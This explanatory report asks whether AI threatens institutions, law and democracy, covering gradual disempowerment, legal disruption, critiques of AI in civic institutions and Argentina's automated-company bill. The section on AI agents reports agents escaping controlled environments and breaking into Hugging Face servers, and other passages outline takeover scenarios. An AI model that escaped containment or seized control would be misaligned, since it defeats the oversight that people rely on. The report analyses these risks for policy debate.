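# Does AI threaten human-centred values, society and laws?

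## What "human-centred" and "existential threat" mean here

Courts, companies, elections, tax systems and professions all developed on the assumption that people do the work, make the decisions and answer for the results. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of that work and makes some of those decisions. Institutions may adapt, as they did to electricity and the computer, or AI may damage them so deeply that the word "existential" fits. Economists, lawyers, philosophers, officials and the companies that build AI disagree about which is more likely.

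Martin Wolf, chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, put the pessimistic case in two columns in June 2026. In *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, which The Irish Times also carried, he sorted the possible harms into a collapse of fundamental human values, some very large specific dangers (attacks on computer systems, engineered pathogens) and widespread disruption. His main example of a value at risk was accountability. A criminal chief executive can go to prison, but he could find no equivalent for a company in which software makes every decision. A week later, again in The Irish Times, he wrote that AI endangered the accountability of persons and institutions, the rule of law, democracy, and "what it means to be human". He argued that AI threatens democracy because it may in time devastate the labour market, which would concentrate wealth, and then political power, in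 a few firms and a few people. He added that an autocratic overthrow of democracy is already under way, but gave no example.

In the second column, Wolf also gave reasons for doubt. He cited a 2025 International Labour Organization overview that put only 3.3 per cent of world employment in the category most exposed to generative AI, and noted that electricity took a long time to raise productivity. Wolf thought nobody knows how fast or how far the change will go, and he saw that uncertainty as a reason to prepare.

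Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, went further in September. In *HRC63* (2026), his opening statement to the UN Human Rights Council, he agreed with "industry insiders" that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". Farge (2026) reported in *UN rights chief warns AI could pose existential threat* that he did not specify the kind of risk, though a spokesperson for his office mentioned disruption to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. In a written statement that followed on 14 September, according to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*, Türk wrote that humanity was "on the cusp of irreversible change" and that all human rights were at risk. He also opposed legal personality for AI systems, the status that lets an entity own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. He argued that identifiable humans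 must remain responsible for what AI systems do.

But several members of the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that month against apocalyptic language, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. One of them, Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Yet in June the panel as a whole had warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" and was advancing faster than governments could adapt, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). Barral's employer sells AI, which is a reason to discount her reassurance a little, but Türk also relied on people inside the industry. Part of the disagreement is about words, because speakers have used "existential" in warnings that cover events as different as a power cut, a rigged election and human extinction.

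### Institutions, and three ways of being human-centred

An institution here is a set of shared rules, roles and norms that govern a field of human action. Law and education are institutions, while a particular court or university is an organisation. A university can go bankrupt without much effect on education. But if students stopped writing their essays and teachers stopped reading them, education would be damaged even if every university in the country stayed open and kept awarding degrees, so counting organisations would miss the damage.

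An institution can be "human-centred" in at least three senses. It may exist for people's benefit. People may run it by filling the roles that make it work. Or people may be held responsible for the harm it does, so that somebody has to explain, pay or go to prison.

A driverless metro line can be human-centred in some of these senses and not others. Passengers benefit from it, perhaps more than they did from the old line, because trains come more often. No driver takes part, but if a train crashes, the operating company and its managers still answer for it. So the line is human-centred in two of the three senses. Now suppose that the control software learns from experience and causes a crash that no engineer could have foreseen, and that the operator, the manufacturer and the software firm each have a good defence in court. Then nobody answers for the crash, although the passengers may still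 be better off on average. By contrast, a line with a driver in every cab and an owner who spends too little on the brakes serves its passengers badly, even though people run it and someone can go to prison for its failures.

The public warnings mix these meanings without distinguishing them. Türk's call for technology that "serves humanity, rather than the other way round" is about benefit. His concern for "human agency" is about taking part. His demand for identifiable humans, like most of Wolf's argument, is about who is accountable. Evidence for one of these worries is not evidence for the others, and an AI system that gives people better results can still remove them from the work and from responsibility for it.

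Law depends especially on people who can be held responsible. Liu, Maas and colleagues pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2020) that legal systems treat human agents as the bearers of rights and duties, and that AI fits neither of the law's two categories, agent and object. Before robots and AI, they noted, the responsible party was always a person or a group of persons, and lawyers argued mainly about guilt and punishment. AI can produce a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly or practically be held responsible for a harm.

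### Severe harm and permanent harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard definition in a 2002 essay, as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord built on this in *The Precipice* (2020), defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and an existential risk as the chance of such a catastrophe. Ord put the risk from AI with goals that conflict with human ones at about 1 in 10 over the next century, higher than all his other sources of risk combined. This figure is a considered judgement, and there is no record of past cases to check it against.

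Both definitions require the harm to be permanent. Under Ord's, a disaster that killed most people would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Neither definition requires deaths, however. Bostrom's classification includes futures in which humanity survives but loses its potential, and Ord gives permanent totalitarian rule as an example.

A threat to institutions could meet the test in the same way. Institutions let societies recover from their mistakes. Voters dismiss a bad government, an appeal court reverses a wrong judgment, and an auditor finds missing money. If people lose control of one institution, the others can usually help to restore it, but if they lose control of all of them, the situation at that moment may continue because no one has both the wish and the power to change it. This might happen even while everyone is alive and well fed. Some researchers think it could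 come about through gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in many small steps and humans lose influence without any sudden takeover. Those who see AI as a normal technology expect institutions to keep adapting.

Bostrom's definition still does not quite fit the worry about institutions, because it concerns humanity's potential. A wise and benevolent machine government might preserve or even fulfil that potential while giving people no say in how they lived. That would be a catastrophe to people who think governing oneself is part of a good life, but not necessarily to those who value self-government only for its results. This report therefore uses "existential threat" a little more broadly than Bostrom or Ord do, to mean a threat of permanent and severe loss, either of humanity itself or of people's power to shape their society. Including the second kind of loss is a value judgement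 that evidence about AI cannot prove.

Some scholars dislike the vocabulary of existential threat because they think it makes light of genocide and other horrors that fall short of the threshold. Hobson and Corry raised another objection in *Global Policy* in 2023, asking whether talk of existential security might erode normal politics and serve powerful interests that claim to speak for humanity. Their objection is especially strong when the threatened thing is an institution, since suspending ordinary procedure to save democracy from AI would itself do some damage to democracy.

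A loss can be severe, permanent or broad without being all three. A wrongful conviction is severe for the person in prison, but a court can quash it. Most people in rich countries can no longer navigate by the stars, and that loss is probably permanent, but it hardly matters. European craft guilds permanently lost their legal powers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. This was severe for the guilds, but other institutions took over their work and people kept their power to shape society. A loss is existential only if it is severe, lasting and broad enough to affect that power.

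Permanence is also the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can observe it in advance. But an observer can check whether the means of going back still exist: trained people, usable records, a legal power to reverse the decision, and somebody with a motive to use it.

### Three degrees of legal disruption

AI's effects can range from a routine adjustment to an irreversible loss. *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), Matthijs Maas's article about AI and the global legal order, offers a scale for law. In legal development, lawmakers patch the rules to fit the new situation. In displacement, technical means of controlling behaviour replace the rules. In destruction, the rules lose their force.

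Drones illustrate all of them, and Liu and colleagues used them to show that one technology can affect law in several ways at once. A parliament develops the law when it decides who pays for a drone crash and where drones may not fly. A police force that watches a district from the air moves towards displacement, because it relies more on machinery and less on rules and officers. A gang that flies drugs over a customs post helps destroy the border rules.

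Displacement is the least familiar of these. *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (Maas, 2021) separates three routes to it: software may make rules and settle disputes, it may monitor and enforce, or a system's design may replace a rule by making the forbidden act impossible. For example, a car that cannot exceed the speed limit hardly needs a speeding law. Such a car may save lives, but it also removes the hearing at which a driver could have contested a ticket by arguing that he was rushing someone to hospital.

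In 2019, Maas thought that developing international law could in principle address many of the challenges AI poses to it, and that automated international law was unlikely. But he expected AI to destroy international law in key areas, because the gaps would be hard to patch and AI's strategic advantages would weaken powerful states' reasons for following the rules. His forecast concerns law between states, which no police force enforces. National courts and tax offices can compel obedience, so the forecast does not extend to domestic institutions without further argument.

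Liu and colleagues' model also explains when a new technology disrupts law. In the model, technology matters to law because it lets people do new things. Three obstacles can prevent any new use: the capability may not exist yet, nobody may have noticed what it allows, or people may know but hold back because they think the use is wrong or too dangerous. Their example of the third is a 2019 proposal to connect AI to the United States' nuclear forces. The obstacles disappear at different times, so one invention can disrupt the law repeatedly, years apart. An institution that looks unharmed soon after AI arrives may only be at an early stage of disruption.

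The legal system can also cause the problem itself. For example, police may adopt facial recognition to better enforce existing criminal law, and its wider effects may then undermine other legal norms. Liu and colleagues acknowledged, however, that law adapts in small steps and has proved surprisingly resilient to moderate shocks, and that some lawyers think existing doctrine can cope with AI with little change.

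The scale measures what happens to rules, so it does not directly show how badly people are affected. The destruction of one treaty may be only a misfortune. Development can be worse than it sounds. For example, a legislature could follow proper procedure in granting legal personality to AI systems, and that might leave no human accountable.

### AI agents

Much of the current alarm is about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running software, buying goods or sending messages. When a chatbot drafts a letter, a person still has to read, sign and send it. An agent can do the whole job, so it can fill a role in an institution, whereas earlier software could only help the person in that role.

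In late 2026, AI agents can carry out complex sequences of tasks with little or no supervision, according to Türk's statement of 14 September. AI produces new apps in large numbers and contributes to scientific discovery. It also does a growing share of building AI. The developer Anthropic wrote, in a post that Wolf quoted, that this trend points towards a system able to design its own successor. Agents can also break into computer systems. According to CNA's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*, OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped supposedly controlled environments and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI software. Anthropic, Meta and other companies have reported similar incidents during tests.

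The break-in is good evidence of skill and weak containment, but poor evidence on whether an agent can do the work of a judge or a tax inspector, or whether anyone will let it. Greater output also may not lead to greater use. Wolf cited his colleague John Burn-Murdoch's observation that the surge in AI-made apps had not brought a matching rise in app use.

### Four questions for each institution

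Judging a particular case starts with asking which human role the institution depends on. A court, for example, needs someone who weighs the evidence and can give reasons, and an election needs voters who make up their own minds. Headcount is a bad guide, because an institution may employ thousands of people in roles it could lose without harm and depend on only a few others.

AI can take over that role while a person still holds the post. If an official approves several hundred machine recommendations an hour, the machine is making the decisions. Two things help show whether AI has taken over or is only assisting: how often the person departs from its recommendations, and what difficulty or penalty they face for doing so.

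A further question is whether people inside the institution can notice harm and correct it. To do so, they need to see the errors, know enough to recognise them, and have the authority and time to act. Complaints from outside can help, but only if somebody inside can respond to them.

Finally, it matters whether people can undo the change. A parliament can repeal a statute within a year if it has the votes. Rebuilding an office takes much longer when the experienced clerks left ten years ago and no one has trained their successors. A company or a country may also refuse to go back while its rivals continue.

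## Two arguments that AI weakens the institutions that serve people

A company that keeps people in charge while its rivals automate may lose customers until it automates too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument for existential risk largely on pressures like this. Most earlier writing on the subject described a sudden disaster, in which someone misuses a powerful AI system, or a system with its own goals deceives its makers and seizes control. The paper argues that many small, sensible decisions to automate could end just as badly, even if every machine did what its owner asked.

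### Gradual disempowerment in six claims

The first claim is that large social systems, such as economies and governments, broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. The paper calls this fit between a system and people's wants "alignment", a word that AI researchers normally use for whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended. The claim does not imply that existing societies are just or satisfy everybody.

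The second claim is that two things keep these systems aligned. One is explicit alignment, in which people steer them on purpose by voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing one product over another. The other is implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work and cooperation.

The paper's example is a cup of coffee. A customer in a rich country can buy one almost anywhere because farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas each do part of the work, mostly for their own benefit. They don't have to care about her. They serve her because she has money, which she has mainly because somebody pays her to do useful work. If machines could grow, ship and brew the coffee, and also do her job, the café and her employer could still operate. But she would lose her wage and the café would lose its reason to serve her, even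 if nobody wished her any harm.

Governments have depended on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, thought this need pushed states to become more responsive to their populations. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture has depended on people too, because an ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues thought implicit alignment probably matters more than elections and other deliberate controls, but that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

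The third claim is that both kinds of alignment weaken as the systems rely less on people. Even explicit alignment weakens, because a strike has little force against an employer who does not need the strikers, and a boycott has little force if the boycotters have no money to withhold. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI may compete with people in nearly all mental work, which could leave them with no other tasks to move to.

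Several incentives would lead firms to replace people with AI. Firms that delegate more to AI may decide faster and better than firms that insist on human supervision. Software can be copied cheaply, without the years it takes to train a human expert. Employers must pay payroll taxes and meet safety rules for human workers, but few such requirements apply to AI. If people expect machines to take over an occupation, fewer will train for it, so employers will need the machines sooner.

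The fourth claim is that existing systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Online platforms, for example, test different versions of their content to find which holds attention longest. An AI system could search for psychological weak points much faster, and people would have less time to learn to protect themselves.

The fifth claim is that the economy, culture and the state affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. The sixth is that if all three drift away from human interests together, people will end up disempowered, which the paper defines as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In the worst case, people could become unable to keep themselves alive.

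### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or become richer, but their share of influence shrinks. The economy grows quickly, but more and more of its activity has nothing to do with human needs. Crime is low and public services run well. Elections continue, but politicians depend on AI systems to understand the law and how to change it, and the government no longer needs the public's cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists from these cultures have better tools and larger audiences than before, but the cultures remain marginal within modern states.

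In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs despite living in a wealthy economy. AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy. Companies might also stop making the goods people need, because human customers have too little money to be worth supplying. The paper compares people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems that feed them.

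Absolute disempowerment would be a catastrophe. The paper called relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct resources to goals they chose. If it were permanent, it would also meet the broader definition of an existential threat. But it would be hard to notice, because growth, crime rates and hospital waiting times might all be improving.

### How a loss in one system spreads

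The economy, culture and the state can often correct one another, but Kulveit and colleagues argued that their influence on one another can do harm as easily as good. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape legislation and attitudes to smoking. Similarly, a company that earns more by replacing staff with AI can spend part of the gain on lobbying and advertising for further replacement, and then earn more again. Governments competing for economic and military advantage also have reasons to allow this.

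Attempts to repair one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and a government responds by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. Everyone can still afford food, but citizens now rely on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the government later restricts the right to protest, they have less to bargain with. Similarly, a state that protects its people from manipulative AI content must acquire more power over what they may read and say.

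The main evidence for this argument is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Its government can keep the elite and the army loyal by sharing the money with them, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, although it kept taxing wages and so still needed its workers. Political scientists disagree about how much of the autocracy in other oil states is due to oil.

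The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related argument, which she calls the accumulative hypothesis. She contrasts it with "decisive" accounts, in which a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises Kasirzadeh's scenario as a combination of manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and rights violations. A society may be able to survive each of these alone, but together they wear down its ability to recover, until a shock it would once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in breakdown, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, society's institutions may work very well after they have stopped serving people.

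### Do institutions serve only the people they need?

Rich countries spend heavily on children, pensioners and disabled people, many of whom do little or no paid work. This is an obvious problem for the idea of implicit alignment. If institutions served people only in return for labour, we would expect pensions to have been among the first benefits cut.

States' need for workers most easily explains why they care for children, who will work later. Kulveit and colleagues saw mass schooling partly as a response to states' need for educated workers and willing soldiers. Those needs do not explain why states care for a retired woman of eighty-five, or for a man whose disability will always prevent him from working.

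A defender of the argument would probably reply that people with power protect the retired woman and the disabled man. The woman has a vote, perhaps some savings, and children who work. The man may have relatives who pay taxes, and most workers know that they could become disabled and hope to grow old. On this view, an institution always needs somebody, even if not the person it serves. When machines can do everyone's work, the protectors lose their leverage too.

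The reply saves the premise but also weakens it. People are now protected by votes, property, law and affection, and none of these disappears when a machine can do someone's job. For example, a pensioner's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. So the argument also needs to show that votes and property stop protecting people when nobody depends on the work of the voters and owners.

The paper gives some support for this. An election result has little effect unless soldiers and police respect it, and automated forces might obey whoever controls them. On property, Kulveit and colleagues cited Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. However, the aristocrats did not starve, and many of their descendants are still rich, so their history is better evidence for relative disempowerment than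 for absolute disempowerment.

Children also show that people can be well cared for and have no power. A child in a rich country usually has food, schooling and affection, but cannot vote, and adults make the important decisions. Most people accept this because the child will grow up. If adults were permanently in the same position, they might be content, but they would have lost their say in important decisions, which is what "disempowerment" refers to.

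So the premise does not hold for every individual, but it is more plausible for a whole population at once. That has never been tested directly, because no society has yet been able to do without the work of most of its people.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objected in August 2026 that the gradual scenarios contain hardly any opposition. He found that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues use only positive feedback, in which each change encourages more of the same. Real societies also contain negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that limits it. If AI destroys jobs, for instance, angry voters may elect a government that restricts it, which reduces the job losses. He thought both papers treated technology as the main driver of history and people as onlookers.

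Jedlička pointed to past and present conflicts over technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and Hollywood's writers have gone on strike for rules on its use. The workers under threat today are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also doubted that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI.

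His other main point is that people act on how they interpret their situation, and their actions can then change it. A sound bank will fail if enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Beliefs about AI could have effects on a similar scale, but a widely believed forecast of disempowerment might lead people to prevent it rather than bring it about. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI produces a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology exists.

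The history he cites is less encouraging than he suggests. The Luddites lost, and he accepted that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also conceded that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any unrest broke out. He was a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discussed regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against relying too much on AI, and thought it was still possible to intervene. They expected resistance but thought it would usually fail, because "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not". A cautious company loses business to a reckless one. A country that gives up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence becomes weaker than countries that don't, so the strongest states may be the ones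 whose citizens have the least influence.

The strength of this answer depends on the kind of competition. Companies can go bankrupt and armies can lose wars, but states rarely disappear, and one with a large market can set conditions for foreign firms that sell there. Public courts don't compete for criminal cases, although businesses can take their disputes to private arbitrators. Those who resist can also change the rules for all competitors. In the 1840s, a British mill owner who cut his workers' hours risked losing business to other mills, but the Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited the hours of women and young people in every textile mill in the country.

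But the mill owners needed their workers, and the Hollywood studios needed their writers. Workers have usually won concessions when they had something to withhold. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where power comes from, resistance like Jedlička's may work well for some years and then stop working. Much therefore depends on whether people object strongly enough while employers and governments still need them, and whether any laws they win by then will last.

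### Harm by design

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, argued in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that courts, universities and newspapers that adopt AI will get worse at what they do, until people no longer believe in them. They posted the article in December 2025, and the *UC Law Journal* published it in 2026. The article calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". These include generative systems such as chatbots, predictive systems such as facial recognition, and automated decision systems such as those that moderate content online.

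They start with an account of why institutions last. People accept an institution's rules because they believe in its purpose and its competence. Ranks and roles make clear who is responsible for what. The institution can adapt because people inside it can argue about the rules. For example, the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to preventing birth defects after the polio vaccine succeeded.

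Hartzog and Silbey made three charges. The first is that AI erodes expertise. When one employee takes over from another, she learns how the work is done and adjusts it to new circumstances. If software does the work, this learning doesn't happen. They thought the institution would lose whether the AI system was right or wrong. If it is right, the staff get out of practice and the institution values them less. If it is wrong, somebody has to find and fix the mistake, or pass it on to the public. Their evidence for the loss of skill was early and limited. It included a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI, but self-reported effort is weak evidence of what those workers will be able to do in ten years.

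They also claimed that AI can only draw on the past and rarely produces original ideas, so an institution run on it would stop learning. This claim is much less convincing now that AI systems contribute to scientific discovery. But the loss of human expertise does not depend on AI being unoriginal. The loss may even be worse if AI is excellent, because there is then less reason to train beginners.

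Their second charge is that AI short-circuits decisions by removing the moments when people reflect and object. Suppose a health insurer uses an AI filter to decide which bills to pay. A patient learns that her treatment will cost more but not why, and the moral choice about whom to cover has become a software setting. Or suppose a tax office tells a man that he owes $100,000. When he asks why, the officials answer that they do not know exactly how the system reached the figure but that it makes no calculation errors. That answer leaves him unable to argue and the officials unable to find out whether their rule is bad.

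Hartzog and Silbey added that a machine cannot show moral courage because it has no job to lose. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile attack, which turned out to be a false alarm. His case illustrates why someone should have the authority to doubt a machine. But Petrov worked with an automated warning system, so his case supports keeping a person in charge of such systems and does not show that institutions must avoid them.

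The third charge is that AI isolates people. Institutions need members who can put up with one another, and people get no practice at that with a chatbot that flatters them and never gets tired. In one cited survey, about half of the workers who had received "workslop", meaning AI output that creates work for whoever has to deal with it, thought the sender less creative, capable and reliable than before, and 42 per cent thought the sender less trustworthy. In another, half of the students said that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. This is the weakest evidence for any of the charges, because careless memos annoy readers whether or not AI wrote them, and students feeling less connected to their teachers does not show that civic life is collapsing.

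The authors blamed the design of AI, not its misuse. They relied on the idea of an affordance, a use that an object's properties invite. A mug, for example, invites people to lift it to their mouths. In their view, AI systems invite people to hand over tasks, skip deliberation and avoid each other. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they held that in most cases the technology does this damage while working exactly as intended. A university can expel a student who uses AI to cheat. It is much harder to deal with a lecturer who honestly uses AI to save time on marking, because the feature that saves him time also keeps him from reading the essays, which was how he learned what his students had misunderstood.

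If that is right, using AI more carefully will not solve the problem. Hartzog and Silbey therefore dismissed ethics principles, individual consent and risk-management procedures as half measures, and called for bans on practices such as facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data.

But their argument depends on how people use AI as well as on its design. They granted that AI might fulfil its promise if people were less tempted by shortcuts, and they blamed short-term political and financial incentives for making its effects worse. They also argued that organisations under pressure weaken the safeguards other scholars had proposed for using AI in a bureaucracy, such as clear human lines of accountability and staff who can check that the system works. They may well be right, but this is a prediction about managers and politicians, and an office with enough time and staff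 might use the same software with much less damage. In their most prominent example, the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, it is also hard to separate the software's effects from the leaders' choices, because the leaders wanted to automate as much of government as possible.

The article itself describes a successful defence in a footnote. When commercial legal databases offered law schools cheap access on condition that they trained students on those products, universities in several countries built free public databases of law. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the psychologist Marcus praised the article warmly but wanted "generative" in its title, because he thought its argument applied to current approaches and not to every conceivable kind of AI. If so, other designers may be able to avoid the faults of today's systems.

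### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a reply in January 2026. According to his abstract, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, the original article never states what it is comparing AI with. It seems to compare AI with ideal institutions, where courts deliberate openly and universities inquire freely, but real ones often fall short of this. Perlman wanted to know when AI might reduce existing failures as well as when it would add to them.

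Perlman's best example is legal help. A tenant who faces eviction and cannot afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect advice from an AI system and no advice, so a comparison with a competent human lawyer is irrelevant to her. His question is fair even though his law school's enthusiastic adoption of AI gives him an interest in the matter and, as he disclosed, Anthropic's model Claude helped draft the reply.

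It does not fully answer Hartzog and Silbey, though, because they were concerned with what happens to institutions over time. The tenant may get better help this year than before. But if law firms also stop giving junior lawyers the simple cases they used to learn from, there may be fewer good lawyers in twenty years, and fewer people able to tell when the AI system's advice is wrong. A comparison made in a single year would show only the benefit.

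The legal scholar Paul Horwitz reviewed both pieces in April 2026 for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He admired the original article for treating institutions as social processes and not just as producers of educated students or healthy patients. But he thought the decline it describes began before AI, which he called "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". Public trust in institutions had been falling for years. In 2020, reporters at the New York Times protested about the conduct of the opinion section, where they did not work, and the publisher gave in. Horwitz saw this as a sign that people had already stopped respecting institutional roles and that leaders had stopped defending them.

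The article itself offers support for his view. Hartzog and Silbey relied for their account of civic life on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who dated Americans' withdrawal from their communities to the last third of the twentieth century, long before today's chatbots. This makes the damage from AI harder to measure, because an institution that declines after adopting AI might have declined anyway. But an institution that is already weak may also be less able to withstand a new strain.

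Horwitz also noticed that the two sides use different standards. Perlman weighs costs against benefits for each application. Hartzog and Silbey can be read as arguing for precaution because the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible. Precaution makes sense for irreversible harms, but their article explains how expertise fades in much more detail than why a society could not rebuild it.

### What each argument predicts

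Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that people's bargaining power will fall wherever AI replaces their work, even if the service they receive improves. It also implies that companies and governments that insist on keeping people in important roles will lose out to those that do not, and that the winners will use their gains to change laws and attitudes in their favour. Kulveit and colleagues suggested several measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation, which indicates whether people can still understand it.

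These arguments would be weaker if governments kept or extended people's rights as the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) fell, or if a country that restricted AI did as well as its neighbours. In his critique, Jedlička predicts something similar, that strikes, votes and new laws will slow or redirect the use of AI, with different results in different countries. Protests that had no such effect would not support his prediction.

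Good news in the early years would prove little, however, because employers and governments still depend heavily on human work, and so the argument does not yet predict a general loss of power. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues used as an illustration, wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. A theory that can explain both rising and falling wages is hard to refute, so it is worth looking at particular institutions where AI has already replaced people in an important role.

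If Hartzog and Silbey are right, the more an institution uses AI, the more it should suffer, even when honest staff use the product as its makers intended. Its staff should become worse at judging the work for themselves, the people it serves should find decisions harder to challenge, and trust in it should fall. A court or university that used AI heavily for years and still trained its beginners and corrected its mistakes would be strong evidence against their argument. Damage that stopped when managers changed the rules but kept the software would also be strong evidence against it, because the fault would then lie in how people had used the software.

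Perlman's reply implies that the results will be mixed, depending on what help people had before, and that those who had none will benefit most. If Horwitz is right, the same kinds of decline should appear in institutions that have hardly used AI, and in the years before AI arrived.

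## Companies run by AI: Argentina's bill of 2026

On 1 June 2026, Argentina's government sent the Senate a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. The bill would recognise companies with no employees, in which AI agents do the daily work. President Javier Milei calls them "non-human corporations". They resemble the company that worried Martin Wolf, in which software makes every decision and nobody can go to prison.

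Most customers don't care whether a person or a machine packed their order, but the law has always relied on companies having people who make the decisions and can be held responsible for them.

### The first artificial persons

Human beings have legal personality, and so do companies, which lawyers call legal persons. This status does not imply that a company thinks or feels. If a bakery is a company, the company, not the baker, owns the oven, and an unpaid flour supplier can sue the company.

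Limited liability is a separate rule that caps owners' losses at the amount they have put in or promised. Suppose the bakery fails with debts of $100,000 and an oven worth $20,000. The creditors share the $20,000, and the baker keeps her house unless she personally guaranteed the debts.

Towns, monasteries and colleges had legal personality in medieval Europe long before most businesses did. Trading companies later obtained it from their rulers by charter. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, could raise money from strangers, keep it for decades and outlive its founders. Milei compared his proposal to the invention of the limited liability corporation in 1602, according to RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026). But the economic historians Oscar Gelderblom, Abe de Jong and Joost Jonker have found that the company's managers gained limited liability only after years of improvisation.

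The company also had soldiers, forts and the right to make treaties. In 1619 its troops destroyed the Javanese city of Jayakarta and built Batavia, now Jakarta, on the ruins. Two years later they killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands to control the nutmeg trade. The Dutch authorities who had granted its charter were many months away by ship.

In the nineteenth century, forming a company became a routine registration. Britain made limited liability generally available in 1855. In 1896 the House of Lords ruled that Aron Salomon, a bootmaker, did not owe the debts of his failed company, although he owned almost all its shares and its ordinary creditors had received nothing. The judges held that the company was a separate legal person. Companies also gained political rights. In 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled that they may spend without limit on independent political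 advertising.

Legislatures gradually learned to control these artificial persons with audits, published accounts, directors' duties and fines. Most of these controls act on people. An auditor questions the finance director, a prosecutor offers a bookkeeper leniency in return for evidence, and a director who signs false accounts risks prison. The history of the corporation therefore shows that societies can live with powerful artificial persons, but only when human beings run and staff them.

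### What the bill would allow

The government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, May 2026) has more than 270 articles, but only a few concern AI. Article 14 defines an automated company as one that does business through autonomous algorithmic systems or AI agents, without needing employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. Any of the usual types of company can qualify. The founders must declare the automation in the company's statutes and put the word "Automatizada" in its name, to give those who deal with it some warning. The company is liable with its own assets for damage its systems cause. La Gaceta described the same rules when it reported that the bill had reached the Senate as file PE-193/26.

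Under the draft, an automated company may have no staff, but it must still have a human administrator. Article 88 requires one or more persons to manage every company. If that manager is itself a company, Article 92 requires it to appoint a human being to do the job permanently. Article 102 lets administrators use AI to make decisions, but they remain liable and must configure the system and supervise both it and its results.

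That person's duties could still be fairly light. Administrators are liable only for harm they cause through negligence or intent. Article 101 also protects business decisions made in good faith, with enough information and a proper procedure. If the founders choose the simplified type of company, its statutes may waive some of the duties that administrators owe to the company. Article 102 doesn't specify how closely administrators must watch the system or how many automated companies one person may supervise.

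A second new form, the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), goes further. Its members usually hold digital tokens, and a computer protocol carries out some or all of the decisions. The draft requires a promoter to set the organisation up and a human legal representative for acts that need a person. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, emphasised the promoter's unlimited liability, but this covers only obligations from the founding. Article 262 ends it towards third parties once the organisation is registered and takes over those obligations. The legal representative is liable only for intentional wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or breaches of the law, the statutes or instructions. Inspectors need a court order to examine parts of the protocol that are trade secrets, so they may know even less about a DAO's software than the people nominally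 responsible for it, who may themselves know little.

### Milei's version

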